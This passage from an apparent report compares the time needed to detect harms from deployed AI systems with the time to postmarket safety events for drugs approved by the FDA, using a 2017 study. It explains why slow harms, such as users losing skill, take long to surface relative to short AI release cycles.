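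The incidents are also a kind that surfaces quickly. A break-in leaves records on a computer and has a victim with a reason to investigate. A gradual loss of skill among an AI system's users has neither, and it may not have happened on any single day. Most of the dates above also start from the incident, whereas d starts from the decision to deploy the system, which may have come weeks earlier. The record is biased the other way too, because developers fix many faults within hours and never publicise them. Including those faults would lower the typical lag, but slow harms would still take as long to detect.

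Safety problems with medicines can emerge years after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new medicines for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 71 of them (32%) had at least one withdrawal for safety reasons, new warning of the most serious type or safety announcement by the regulator. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years, and only a quarter of first events came within 2.5 years, whereas AI models released in 2026 have all been in use for less than a year.

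The 4.2 years equal about 44 five-week cycles or 31 seven-week cycles (own arithmetic). These figures are not estimates of d for AI. The regulator acts some time after the first evidence of harm, so doctors may have known of a problem earlier. Clinical trials had also removed many drugs with obvious, fast-acting harms before approval, which leaves those whose harms are slower to appear. And a medicine stays chemically the same for decades, so a warning after four years still applies to the product patients are taking, whereas an AI developer on a five-week cycle would have replaced its model dozens of times by then.
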